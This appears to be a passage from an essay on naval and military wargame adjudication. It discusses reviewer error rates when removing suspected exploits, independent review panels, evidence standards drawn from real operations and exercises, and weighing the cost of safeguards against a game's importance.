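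Even careful reviewers will make mistakes. Suppose they examine 20 strange victories, of which 14 come from exploits and six from valid tactics, and judge each correctly 80% of the time. On average they will remove about 11 exploits and one valid tactic. If only six of the 20 come from exploits, they will remove about five exploits and three valid tactics, so more than a third of what they remove will be valid. The second case is more likely after a few rounds of repair, when most of the real faults have gone. The staff should therefore keep the old version of the game and a record of each tactic they removed, in case new evidence supports it.

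During play, the game director has to decide whether a move is an exploit to keep the game moving, but that decision should be provisional. A small panel from outside the sponsor's chain of command should review it afterwards and decide. The panel needs someone who understands the model and someone with experience of the kind of fighting involved. The players should give evidence, but neither they nor the people promoting the concept should vote. Downes-Martin and colleagues list putting a concept's promoters on the adjudication team among the ways to rig a game. Where possible, the panel should not be told whether Blue or Red made the move.

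The best evidence comes from outside the game. The Naval War College's Halsey Alfa programme, which plays the same few scenarios repeatedly, bases its combat tables partly on real operations, exercises, weapons tests and intelligence, according to Burns and colleagues. Expert opinion is weaker, because few officers have fought the kind of war these games represent. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea. Ambler and colleagues report that as early as 1935, Rear Admiral Ernest King said the Navy's wargame rules for aircraft reflected opinion as much as experience, since nobody had tested naval aviation in war.

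The side that wants to remove a result should have to produce the evidence, and the sponsor's plan doesn't count as evidence. This standard would have barred the Midway ruling if that ruling rested only on the planners' assumptions. If there is no good evidence either way, the panel should call the move unresolved, report the game with and without it, and look for an inexpensive real-world test. For example, an air force could find out in a few days whether its pilots can take off in large numbers using lamp signals.

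Downes-Martin and colleagues expect people to resist safeguards like these as slow and expensive, but argue that the time and expense should be weighed against the game's importance to national security. An honest debrief is probably enough for an afternoon's class of cadets, but it is worth adding an outside panel and a second run for a game that will help decide what a navy buys for the next 20 years.
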